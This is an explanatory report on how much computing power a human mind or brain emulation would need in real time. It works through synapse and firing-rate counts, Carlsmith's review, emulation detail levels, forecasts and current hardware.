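# How much computing power it would take to run a human mind in real time

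## What the question asks and how an answer is judged

Since the 1950s, engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers have tried to work out how fast a computer must be to do what a human brain does in real time. They now usually measure this speed in petaflop/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a floating decimal point, and one petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP per second. Published estimates differ widely. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) found estimates ranging from about 0.001 petaflop/s (10^12 FLOP per second), based on simple counts of the brain's signals, to 10^28 petaflop/s (10^43 FLOP per second), for a computer that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules. Some of this disagreement is about the brain, but a good deal of it comes from people answering different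 questions, so the question needs to be defined first.

### Four conditions

On 8 February 2015, a user of Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, a website where writers work out the details of invented worlds, posted an unusually specific version of the question, titled *How powerful of a computer do I need to simulate and emulate*. The user left the software for later and asked only what hardware a human mind would need, in petaflops unless somebody had a better metric. An acceptable system should run in real time, be able to run continuously and pass a Turing test, and react to new information, learn from it and communicate the results. The user offered bonus points for saying how soon such a machine might exist, what its electricity would cost, and how small or fast it could become.

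As worded, one could argue about every one of these conditions.

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Within hours of the question being posted, a reader objected that programs had already passed the test without supercomputers. In the comments, the asker conceded that the test was perhaps a weak one and was meant only to limit the range of acceptable answers. Five minutes of small talk is much easier to pass than several hours of questioning by an expert, so the test can limit the answers, and a pass can be checked, only if the format is specified beforehand.

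Speed is easier to judge. The real-time factor is the time the computer takes divided by the time it simulates. A factor of 1 is real time, a lower factor is faster than real time, and a factor of 100 is a hundred times too slow. The asker's example of an unacceptable machine took five months to simulate ten seconds of brain activity, a factor of about 1.3 million. A system that does not simulate a brain has no simulated time, so its speed has to be compared with how long a person would take to do the same task.

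The asker wavered on whether the machine must run continuously, first ruling out one that is on for a minute and off for the rest of the year, then adding that continuous operation need not be mandatory. Another reader pointed out that human brains do not operate continuously for a year either. The sensible reading is that the machine should not be forced to stop. It may have an equivalent of sleep, but it fails if it must halt after ten simulated seconds because its storage is full, or if it must restart each morning with no memory of the day before.

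The last ability to test is learning. One can give the system a fact or skill that it lacked when it was switched on, wait, and then check whether it can use and explain what it learned. The asker didn't say how long to wait. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce brains in software, grades models by their learning horizon, from no learning at all through seconds and days to years. A person who forgot everything they learned after a few seconds could hardly be said to learn in the ordinary sense, so days seem like the minimum to require, and years would be closer to what people do.

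### The brain in numbers

The human brain works largely through neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that collect incoming signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. When the voltage across the cell's outer membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon. At the far end, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals into a narrow gap, and these slightly raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. The junction between the two neurons is called a synapse, and modellers usually represent the size of its effect with a single number, the synaptic weight. Synaptic weights change with use. Such lasting changes, in synapses and in the neurons themselves, are called plasticity and are the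 basis of learning and memory.

Carlsmith cites a count of 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons in the average adult male brain, along with a nearly equal number of other cells. Synapses are much harder to count. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes Carlsmith's range as 10^14 to 10^15, or about 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron. Any estimate that multiplies by the number of synapses has this tenfold uncertainty, as well as any uncertainty about how often neurons fire.

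The brain also signals in ways other than spikes and synapses. Some neurons exchange current directly, others release chemicals that drift over whole groups of cells, and non-neuronal cells may also take part. One of the main disagreements among people who make these estimates is whether a computer would have to reproduce any of this.

### What a petaflop/s buys today

A computer's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. Arithmetic is much faster on numbers stored in 8 bits than on numbers stored in 64. Manufacturers of AI chips quote the 8-bit speed, while the traditional supercomputer ranking uses the 64-bit speed.

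AMD's MI355X is a convenient example of an AI accelerator, the specialised chip on which companies train and run AI systems. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with a little over 4,000 of these chips, and gives its speed as 317 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 20,000 petaflop/s in 8-bit. That is roughly 0.08 petaflop/s per chip in 64-bit and 5 petaflop/s in 8-bit.

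The fastest public supercomputer is LineShine, in Shenzhen, which still held first place in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it sustained about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak on the standard benchmark, which consists of dense 64-bit algebra. On another benchmark, meant to resemble data-heavy applications, it had the best score in the world with 22 petaflop/s, a hundredth of its speed on the standard benchmark.

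Most of the largest AI clusters are not on the public ranking. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* lists them using estimates from the research firm Epoch AI, which expresses each site's computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, ranks first with the equivalent of 1.1 million. An H100 is rated at roughly 1 petaflop/s for 16-bit arithmetic, so the whole site would provide about 1.1 million petaflop/s at that rated speed.

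| Machine | Arithmetic | petaflop/s | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MI355X accelerator | 64-bit | about 0.08 | 8×10^13 |
| One MI355X accelerator | 8-bit | about 5 | 5×10^15 |
| LineShine | 64-bit | 2,198 | 2.2×10^18 |
| Colossus 2 | 16-bit | about 1,100,000 | 1.1×10^21 |

These reference points go out of date quickly. In 2020 Carlsmith compared his estimates with Nvidia's V100, which cost about $10,000 and ran at about 0.1 petaflop/s (10^14), and with the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars and ran at about 400 petaflop/s (4×10^17). Fugaku, then the fastest machine on the list, is now ninth.

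### Copying the brain or matching what it does

"Run a human mind" can mean running a brain emulation or a behavioural equivalent. A brain emulation is a program that reproduces the brain's internal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. A behavioural equivalent does what a human brain does, by any internal method. A working emulation would also behave like a human brain, but a behavioural equivalent need not contain anything that resembles a neuron.

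The person who asked the question in 2015 defined emulation as mimicking outward behaviour, regardless of internal state, and simulation as modelling the underlying state. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation uses the words the other way round, and Zanichelli and colleagues follow it. In their usage, a simulation matches the outputs, whereas an emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causes. This report uses "emulation" in the roadmap's sense from here on. Because neuroscientists also call almost any running brain model a simulation, "behavioural equivalent" is the safer name for a system that only has to match the outputs.

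Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely invent something plausible, while an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. They therefore set a minimum standard for emulation on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the amount of plasticity and the detail of each model neuron. They also count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons, or roughly 77 billion for a human. A model that meets the minimum standard is a candidate emulation, but measurements are still needed to establish whether it is a faithful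 copy.

The two targets can require very different amounts of computing power. Byrnes illustrates this with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, programs on 25-megahertz home computers imitated it well enough to play the games, with patches for some titles. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful copy struggled to get it to run in real time at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the original speed. Clock speed is a crude measure, and a brain differs from a games console, partly because nobody has the brain's circuit diagrams. Still, the example shows that fidelity alone can multiply a hardware requirement by a hundred or more while making little difference that the player notices.

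It is unclear whether the target is a copy of a brain or a system that behaves like a human mind. The asker wanted a reference answer for fiction about the "emulation-based paths" to advanced machine intelligence, which suggests copying brains. But all four conditions concern what the system does, and a behavioural equivalent could meet them all. One commenter quickly noticed the difference and argued that true artificial intelligence would almost certainly not come from simulating a human brain, since that is unlikely to be an efficient way to get it. The question therefore has two answers, and there is no reason to expect them to be close.

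### Enough, the minimum and the equivalent

The phrase "given the right software" raises a separate problem. Carlsmith looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for a computer to perform any task a human brain can, rather than the lowest such number. He explains the difference using the example of a bridge.

Suppose you want to build a bridge across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only bridge you know of is an old one. If it is made of brick, you can count the bricks and may learn that 100,000 are enough, but one example won't show you the fewest you could use. If it is made of steel, you could still try to work out how many bricks would do the same job as that much steel. But if somebody asks what number of bricks is equivalent to the bridge, there is no answer until they explain what they want to know.

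Carlsmith distinguishes four things that people might mean by the human brain's equivalent in FLOP/s. The first is the speed needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method, and the second is the speed needed to perform them in a brain-like way. The third is the speed needed by a system that engineers could actually find through training and design. The fourth is some looser analogy with computers that people have built. Each can give a different number, and headlines that call a machine "as powerful as a human brain" rarely specify which meaning applies.

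An estimate based on the brain is therefore an upper bound on the minimum computing power needed. If a certain kind of brain model would do everything a person does and needs 1,000 petaflop/s (10^18), the minimum is that or less, possibly much less. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that for at least some tasks the brain may use most of its resources in a nearly optimal way, in which case the upper bound would be close to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. If a computer running at 1,000 petaflop/s fails to act like a person, that is only weak evidence that more computing power is needed, because the computer may instead have the wrong program.

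An estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind also leaves out the work and computation needed to find "the right software". The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any laptop can do the arithmetic for 302 simple model neurons, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of contexts. In machine learning, finding the software also takes computation. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

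It also leaves out memory. Carlsmith assumes the computer has enough storage, and fast enough connections, to keep its arithmetic units busy. This assumption is a reasonable way to isolate one quantity, but he warns against using his figures to judge which actual machines could do the job.

### A forecast with rules

Four years after the worldbuilding question, Aguirre (2019) posted a more formal version, *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts. His question assumes that by 2075 there will be a full brain emulation, an AI that passes a strong Turing test, or a computer system that reaches parity with human intelligence. The system must work at a speed comparable to human thought. The question resolves on a published estimate of the system's computing power that is accurate to within a factor of five. According to Byrnes, the relevant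 figure is the computing power needed five years after the first demonstration, which gives engineers time to make the program more efficient, so the forecast leans towards the minimum needed rather than what the first version uses.

In November 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019) was 160 petaflop/s (1.6×10^17), from 126 forecasters, or about one-fourteenth of LineShine's speed. The middle half of the forecast ran from 0.35 petaflop/s (3.5×10^14), which a single accelerator can reach in 8-bit arithmetic, to 54,000 petaflop/s (5.4×10^19), about twenty-five times LineShine's speed. The upper quartile was about 150,000 times the lower, and the forecasters still gave a 7 per cent probability to less than 0.001 petaflop/s (10^12) and 4 per cent to more than 10^11 petaflop/s (10^26).

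Some of this width must come from the rules, since emulations and behavioural equivalents both qualify and a forecaster has to guess which will arrive as well as how much computing power it will need. The median has moved little since January 2023, when it was 300 petaflop/s (3×10^17) and Byrnes argued that it was too high by a factor of at least 3,000. The only forecaster he could find in the discussion with a specific argument for such large numbers was Aguirre himself, who appealed to the physical limits on energy use. Byrnes also suspected that the question set a lower bar than his own, which was a machine that could do science like the mathematician John von Neumann, and that a very large language model might clear the lower bar by brute force, with a great deal of computation. The median is best taken as a summary of what a small group of interested people believe. The question may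 not resolve until 2075, and their guesses cannot be checked until it does.

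## Counting signals at synapses

The most common way to estimate how much computing power a brain needs is to count the signals that pass between its neurons and assume a computer needs a few arithmetic operations for each. Carlsmith lists nine published estimates of this kind, from 1989 to 2017, ranging from about 0.001 petaflop/s (10^12 FLOP per second) to 100 petaflop/s (10^17). His own, more careful estimate is the best one to work through because he gives his reasons for each input.

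Carlsmith justifies counting signals on the grounds that an event inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A great deal happens inside a neuron that never leaves it, but a model can omit that activity if it gets the signals right for every cell that matters.

Counting the signals at synapses shows a modeller what to reproduce, but not how much computation that takes, because a cell might do a lot of internal work to choose a few outputs. Carlsmith gives an example from cryptography. The number RSA-240 takes only about 800 bits to write down, while a neuron may well receive 10,000 bits or more every second. Yet finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give RSA-240 took the equivalent of about 900 years of work by a single processor core. Neurons presumably don't factorise large numbers, but the example shows that a small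 input can require a large computation. The estimate therefore needs a separate allowance for what a neuron does with its inputs.

### The formula

In its simplest form, the estimate adds two products:

FLOP/s = (synapses × mean firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions)

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The synapse term, on the left, is the computing power needed to model how these arrivals affect the receiving neurons. The firing term, on the right, is the computing power needed to model how each neuron turns its inputs into spikes. Carlsmith also allows for learning, which he thinks would need no more computing power than the synapse term, and for the brain's other signals, which he expects to add little because most of them are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes.

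He rounds the number of neurons up from 86 billion to 10^11. Synapses begin to decay soon after death and are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so anatomists need an electron microscope to see them. This helps explain why estimates of their number still range from 10^14 to 10^15.

### How often neurons fire

The average firing rate has been harder to estimate than the number of synapses. In slices of human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, researchers have driven one type of neuron to fire more than 300 times per second. Most neurons in living animals fire between 0.01 and 10 times per second. The neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted tended to assume an average of 1 to 10.

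Even that is probably too high. An electrode finds a neuron by picking up its spikes, so a neuron that hardly ever fires is easy to miss. Shy Shoham and colleagues argued in 2005 that recordings may overlook large populations of these "silent" cells, and on one estimate they make up more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex. If so, the average over recorded cells would be much higher than the average over all cells.

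Energy use offers a way around this problem, because a neuron uses ATP, the molecule that fuels cells, to pump charged atoms back across its membrane after each spike. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that one spike in the human cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP in total, and that the whole cortex uses about 3.4×10^21 molecules per minute. If all of that went to spikes, each of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons could fire about 1.5 times per second. But the cortex also needs energy for other things, including 28 per cent to maintain the voltage of neurons at rest. Lennie estimated the average rate at 0.16 spikes per second, and got only 0.94 when he chose inputs that all tended to understate the energy per spike. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the entire brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the entire body.

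This seems to me the strongest evidence on firing rates, since an energy budget covers every neuron, including those that no electrode has found.

This estimate is limited to the cortex, which has less than a fifth of the brain's neurons. Some cells elsewhere, such as the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, fire more often. But the formula multiplies the firing rate by the number of synapses, and the cortex has a larger share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons.

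Carlsmith estimated a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second in the whole brain. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, estimated 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14, which is within his range. The agreement is only weak support, because Carlsmith based his firing rate partly on the project's guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. He also notes that the high synapse count and the high firing rate may not be compatible. A spike that reaches 10,000 synapses presumably uses more energy than one that reaches 1,000, so a brain with the most synapses may not have enough energy to fire at the highest rate.

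### What one event costs

The lowest serious estimate for a synaptic event is 1 FLOP. When a spike arrives, a program can just add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's running total. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Artificial neural networks do multiply each input by a weight before adding it, which takes 2 FLOP, but their inputs resemble firing rates more than single spikes. A neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so even by this analogy each spike should take less than 2 FLOP.

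The numbers don't need to be very precise either. One study of synapse sizes found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch put the useful resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, so his figures should be compared with the 8-bit speeds of AI chips.

Real synapses are more complicated than a single addition. The chance that an arriving spike releases any transmitter ranges from below 10 per cent at some synapses to above 90 per cent at others. Paul Christiano thought a program could imitate this unreliability with little computation by drawing random numbers, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways. The effect of a spike also takes time to build up and fade as channels in the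 receiving membrane open and close. In 2010 Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs brain-inspired circuits, allowed 40 FLOP per event to calculate this rise and fall. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could summarise it more simply or leave it out.

Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for anything Carlsmith has missed. It is therefore largely a safety margin, whereas his lower figure of 1 FLOP comes from a specific model of what a synapse does.

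Multiplying the lowest inputs gives 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP per second, or 0.01 petaflop/s. The highest give 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17, or 100 petaflop/s. Of the four factors of ten between these results, two come from the FLOP assumed per event, one from the synapse count and one from the firing rate. The table also gives results for higher firing rates.

| Mean spikes per second | 10^14 synapses, 1 FLOP per event | 10^15 synapses, 100 FLOP per event |
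|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 petaflop/s (10^13) | 10 petaflop/s (10^16) |
| 1 | 0.1 petaflop/s (10^14) | 100 petaflop/s (10^17) |
| 10 | 1 petaflop/s (10^15) | 1,000 petaflop/s (10^18) |
| 100 | 10 petaflop/s (10^16) | 10,000 petaflop/s (10^19) |

Carlsmith thinks an average of 10 spikes per second is possible, though Lennie's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred. An average of 100 spikes per second is very hard to reconcile with the brain's energy budget.

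All of these figures are based on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. A program that updated every synapse once per millisecond would need at least 100 petaflop/s (10^17 flop/s), no matter how rarely the neurons fired.

### Deciding when to fire

The firing term is significant even though there are thousands of synapses for every neuron. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, expected that ratio to make the term negligible. But in this estimate a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once per second or less, whereas a typical simulation updates each neuron a thousand times per second to see whether it should fire. This difference in frequency roughly cancels the difference in number.

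In 2004, the mathematical neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published a comparison of neuron models that gives their operation counts. Integrate-and-fire point neurons, which add up their inputs and fire when the total reaches a threshold, needed the least computation. The simplest of these takes about 5 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time, but Izhikevich advised against using it because it can't reproduce some basic behaviors of cortical neurons, such as firing less and less often under a steady input. His own two-equation model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, and he reported that it could reproduce these behaviors.

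At 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, each neuron takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second. For 10^11 neurons, the firing term comes to 0.5 to 1.3 petaflop/s (5×10^14 to 1.3×10^15 FLOP/s).

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second. If each spike takes 1 FLOP to process, the synapses require 1,000 FLOP per second, and computing whether the neuron fires takes 5 to 13 times as much. With 10,000 synapses, the two amounts are about equal. The synapses require far more computation than the firing only if each spike takes much more than 1 FLOP to process.

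A low firing rate therefore reduces the total less than one would expect from the synapse term. If a program has to update every neuron every millisecond, the total can't fall below about 0.5 petaflop/s (5×10^14), even if the neurons hardly ever fire. To get down to 0.01 petaflop/s (10^13), Carlsmith has to assume a much simpler neuron that performs a single operation every 10 milliseconds, like a unit in an artificial neural network. Other methods may also reduce the total. Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several time-steps and then work out all its output spikes for that period at once, and Sarpeshkar appears to count the computation for the firing decision only when the neuron fires.

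At the upper end, Carlsmith allows 100 petaflop/s (10^17) for firing decisions, enough to run the more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron. Most of these figures are based on Izhikevich's operation counts, which Carlsmith did not verify.

### Why the older estimates agree

Sarpeshkar and four other authors on Carlsmith's list used the same formula but got different numbers. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second. Carver Mead, a pioneer of neuromorphic hardware, used the same rate a year later but assumed ten times as many synapses. In 1998 Nick Bostrom assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark assumed 10,000 synapses per neuron and one spike per second.

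| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Synaptic events per second | Published result, counting each operation as 1 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 | 10 petaflop/s (10^16) |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 10^17 | 10 petaflop/s (10^16) |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5×10^16 | 100 petaflop/s (10^17) |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4×10^14 | 5 | 1.2×10^15 | at least 60 petaflop/s (6×10^16) |
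| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 | 1 petaflop/s (10^15) |

The last column makes the estimates look more comparable than they are, since only Sarpeshkar and Tegmark gave their results in FLOP. Mead counted "complex operations", and Carlsmith points out an error in his arithmetic, as his inputs multiply to ten times the result he published.

The five authors' estimates fall within a factor of 100 of each other, but they all used the same formula, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent estimates would be. Most of the difference between them comes from the firing rate. At 1 spike per second, the event counts of Merkle, Bostrom, Sarpeshkar and Tegmark all fall between 2.4×10^14 and 10^15, and the remaining spread comes from uncertainty about the number of synapses. Some of the agreement is also luck. Bostrom's and Sarpeshkar's results differ by less than a factor of two,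 although Bostrom counted about 40 times as many events and Sarpeshkar assumed about ten times as much computation for each.

If synaptic events are the wrong thing to count, all of these estimates are wrong, and adding more of the same kind would not help. Merkle also used a partly separate method. He estimated how much energy a spike loses as it travels a given distance, combined this with the number of synapses along the way, and arrived at about 2×10^15 synaptic operations per second, a fifth of his other figure. This method avoids guessing the firing rate but still assumes that the synaptic operation is the right unit.

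AI Impacts reproduces a table of older estimates but warns that it has not reviewed them and that some do not look credible even at first sight.

### Carlsmith's verdict and its critics

Carlsmith concluded that 1 petaflop/s (10^15) is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the probability that more than a million petaflop/s (10^21) is required at less than 10 per cent. Quoting only the 1 petaflop/s figure omits much of his uncertainty, because his wording allows a probability of nearly one half that 1 petaflop/s is too little, and the requirement could be thousands of times larger.

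Carlsmith's central figure is the middle of the range from 0.01 to 100 petaflop/s, counting in powers of ten. Carlsmith (2020) says in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer review, that he was more persuaded by the arguments that less would be enough than by the arguments that more is needed. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. One study found that the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons varied along only about ten dimensions. A computer does reliable arithmetic, so it might not need all those copies.

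He acknowledges that his training is in philosophy and that he did not interview a representative sample of experts. He also suspects that the people who agreed to talk to him leaned towards lower numbers. He says that he did not analyse synapses, firing decisions and learning independently. He began with 1 FLOP per synaptic event and then considered how much extra would cover the complications. The similar ranges he gives for all three therefore result partly from his method, so they do not confirm each other.

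Several of the scientists he interviewed were unconvinced by simple models. De Schutter told him that many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis and persist out of habit. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the roundworm *C. elegans*, thought one should plan for the worst case as long as nobody knows how much one can simplify. Eric Jonas pointed to a history of over-optimism in neuroscience and thought that processing in the dendrites alone might multiply the computing power needed by 10 to 100,000.

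An experiment supports Jonas's doubts. In 2017 he and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter any part of it, which no one can do with a brain. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. If these methods fail on a chip that engineers fully understand, their failure to find complex computation inside neurons is weak evidence that none is there.

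Carlsmith replies to such arguments that ignorance alone is no reason to favour large numbers. A neuroscientist may be right to keep every detail in the model until somebody shows that it is dispensable, but a person who needs an estimate now should choose the most likely answer, not the most cautious one. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which answer is most likely, and experts who start from simple models will disagree about that with experts who start from the biology.

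Other estimates fall above and below Carlsmith's range. According to AI Impacts, participants in a workshop on brain emulation considered three levels of detail most plausible, and these would need 1,000 petaflop/s (10^18), 10^7 petaflop/s (10^22) and 10^10 petaflop/s (10^25). All three are above his range, but they are estimates for copying a brain rather than just matching its abilities. The Metaculus median is also slightly above his range, while Byrnes's criticism of the earlier median implies 0.1 petaflop/s (10^14) or less.

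Open Philanthropy wanted the estimate to help forecast when it would become feasible to train different kinds of advanced AI systems. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was studying that question, and she drew on his analysis because the computation needed to train a system depends partly on the computation needed to run it. Any error in the figure for the brain could therefore carry over into her forecast. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and it now publishes the review with a note that some of the content may be out of date.

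The hardware comparison certainly is. On paper, twenty MI355X chips running 8-bit arithmetic would now reach the top of Carlsmith's range.

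## How much biological detail must be copied

An estimate based on synaptic events assumes that spikes and synaptic weights capture everything in the brain that affects behaviour. If other things matter, such as the shape of each neuron or the chemistry inside it, a program has to keep track of them too, which takes much more computing power.

Whole brain emulation depends on the brain having at least one scale below which the details can be ignored without losing accuracy. Many systems have this property, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation in their 2008 roadmap. A physicist can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following each atom, and a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip as long as they reliably produce ones and zeros. Turbulent water lacks scale separation, so nobody can predict the large eddies exactly without following the small ones.

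Nobody knows what level of biological detail a simulation must copy. Experimenters have changed an animal's response in a sensory task by stimulating a single neuron, which is some evidence against models that only track the average activity of large groups of neurons. This result does not show how much of each neuron's interior a model must include.

Copying more detail can also make up for not knowing how the brain works. Simulating ion channels takes a lot of computing power, but their physics is fairly well understood, whereas a modeller who replaces a whole brain region with a simple program needs to know what the region does. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that the first emulations might need more detail than later ones, because engineers wouldn't yet know what they could leave out.

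### The levels and their cost

The roadmap has eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list by the neuroscientist John Fiala. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the processing power for eight of them by multiplying the number of things to track, the operations each one needs per update, and the number of updates per second. They gave no figure for the two coarsest levels, which describe the brain as modules or connected regions, or for a quantum simulation.

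| Level | What the model tracks | Number of entities | FLOP per entity | Steps per second | petaflop/s (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of neuron populations | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 1 (10^15) |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and synapses | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 1,000 (10^18) |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in parts of neurons | 10^15 compartments, 10 variables each | 10^3 per compartment per millisecond | 10^4 | 10^7 (10^22) |
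| 6 | Also transmitters and products of metabolism | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^10 (10^25) |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^11 (10^26) |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^12 (10^27) |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^15 (10^30) |
| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^28 (10^43) |

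The last step is the largest and increases the computing power required by a factor of 10^13. The number of molecules accounts for a factor of 10^4, and the time-step accounts for the other 10^9, because molecules move so quickly that the program would have to update them 10^15 times per second.

All but two of the eight results follow from their inputs. Carlsmith pointed out that the figure of 10^18 FLOP per second for spiking networks seems inconsistent with the method used in the rest of the table, since 10^15 connections at 10 FLOP each, a thousand times per second, come to 10^19. Level 5 is also hard to reproduce. At 10^3 FLOP per millisecond each, 10^15 compartments would need 10^21 FLOP per second, a tenth of the published result. Errors of this size matter little in a table that covers 28 powers of ten, but many people quote the 10^18 by itself.

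Later authors also quote different parts of the table. Carlsmith gives the full range, from 10^15 to 10^43. Zanichelli and colleagues give 10^15 to 10^30, which omits single molecules, while AI Impacts (2015) lists only levels 4 to 6. Zanichelli and colleagues also repeat an upper figure for memory, 1.12×10^28 bits, which comes from an arithmetic error in the roadmap's appendix. Storing 14 bytes for each of the appendix's 10^15 compartments takes 1.12×10^17 bits.

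In an informal poll, participants in the roadmap's workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, but that capturing everything ion channels and internal chemical signals contribute would probably take level 6 or finer. Carlsmith warns that the attendees were unlikely to be a representative sample.

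Even this favoured range covers a factor of ten million. LineShine has enough raw speed to run a spiking network, the lower end of the range, at least by the published figure. Level 5 would take about nine times the rated speed of Colossus 2, and level 6 about 9,000 times. The poll records what interested experts believed in 2008, but it can't replace an experiment that removes some detail and checks whether the behaviour changes.

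### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues avoided the extremes and worked out what two particular kinds of model would need.

The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. These are point neurons whose voltage *u* drifts back to its resting value when no input arrives:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I

Here *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the resistance of the membrane and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When the voltage *u* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the program resets *u*. After a spike, each synapse produces a current that rises smoothly and then fades, along a curve called an alpha function. This captures the timing of inputs better than a single addition does, but all inputs still arrive at the same point on the neuron.

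The more complex scenario uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, based on the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to explain the spikes of the squid's giant axon:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

The left side is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. The last three terms on the right are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each has its own equation because the gates respond to the voltage with a delay. By Izhikevich's count, simulating one such neuron for a millisecond takes 1,200 FLOP, compared with 5 for the simplest integrate-and-fire neuron.

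In this scenario, each neuron has five compartments with separate voltages, and current flows between neighbouring compartments when their voltages differ. The synapses follow a model by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram in which each synapse has a limited supply of resources. Each spike uses up part of the supply, which takes time to recover, so successive spikes in a rapid burst have less and less effect.

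Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate on *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report, that a human-scale simulation would need about 10 exaflop/s (10^19 FLOP/s). They do not show the calculation there or say which scenario it refers to. In the full report, they conclude that a human model of this kind would need a very large cluster of AI chips, but that the largest existing clusters could run it.

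Their figures for the mouse suggest that the estimate depends heavily on the method. The website gives 5 to 10 petaflop/s (5×10^15 to 10^16) for a mouse brain, while the report gives about 0.1 petaflop/s (10^14), or 0.3 to 4 million FLOP per second for each neuron. If a human neuron needed as much computing power as a mouse neuron in the report, 86 billion of them would need only 26 to 340 petaflop/s (2.6×10^16 to 3.4×10^17). The website's figures may be higher because they are for a simulation that updates every synapse at every time-step, while the report's are for one that does not.

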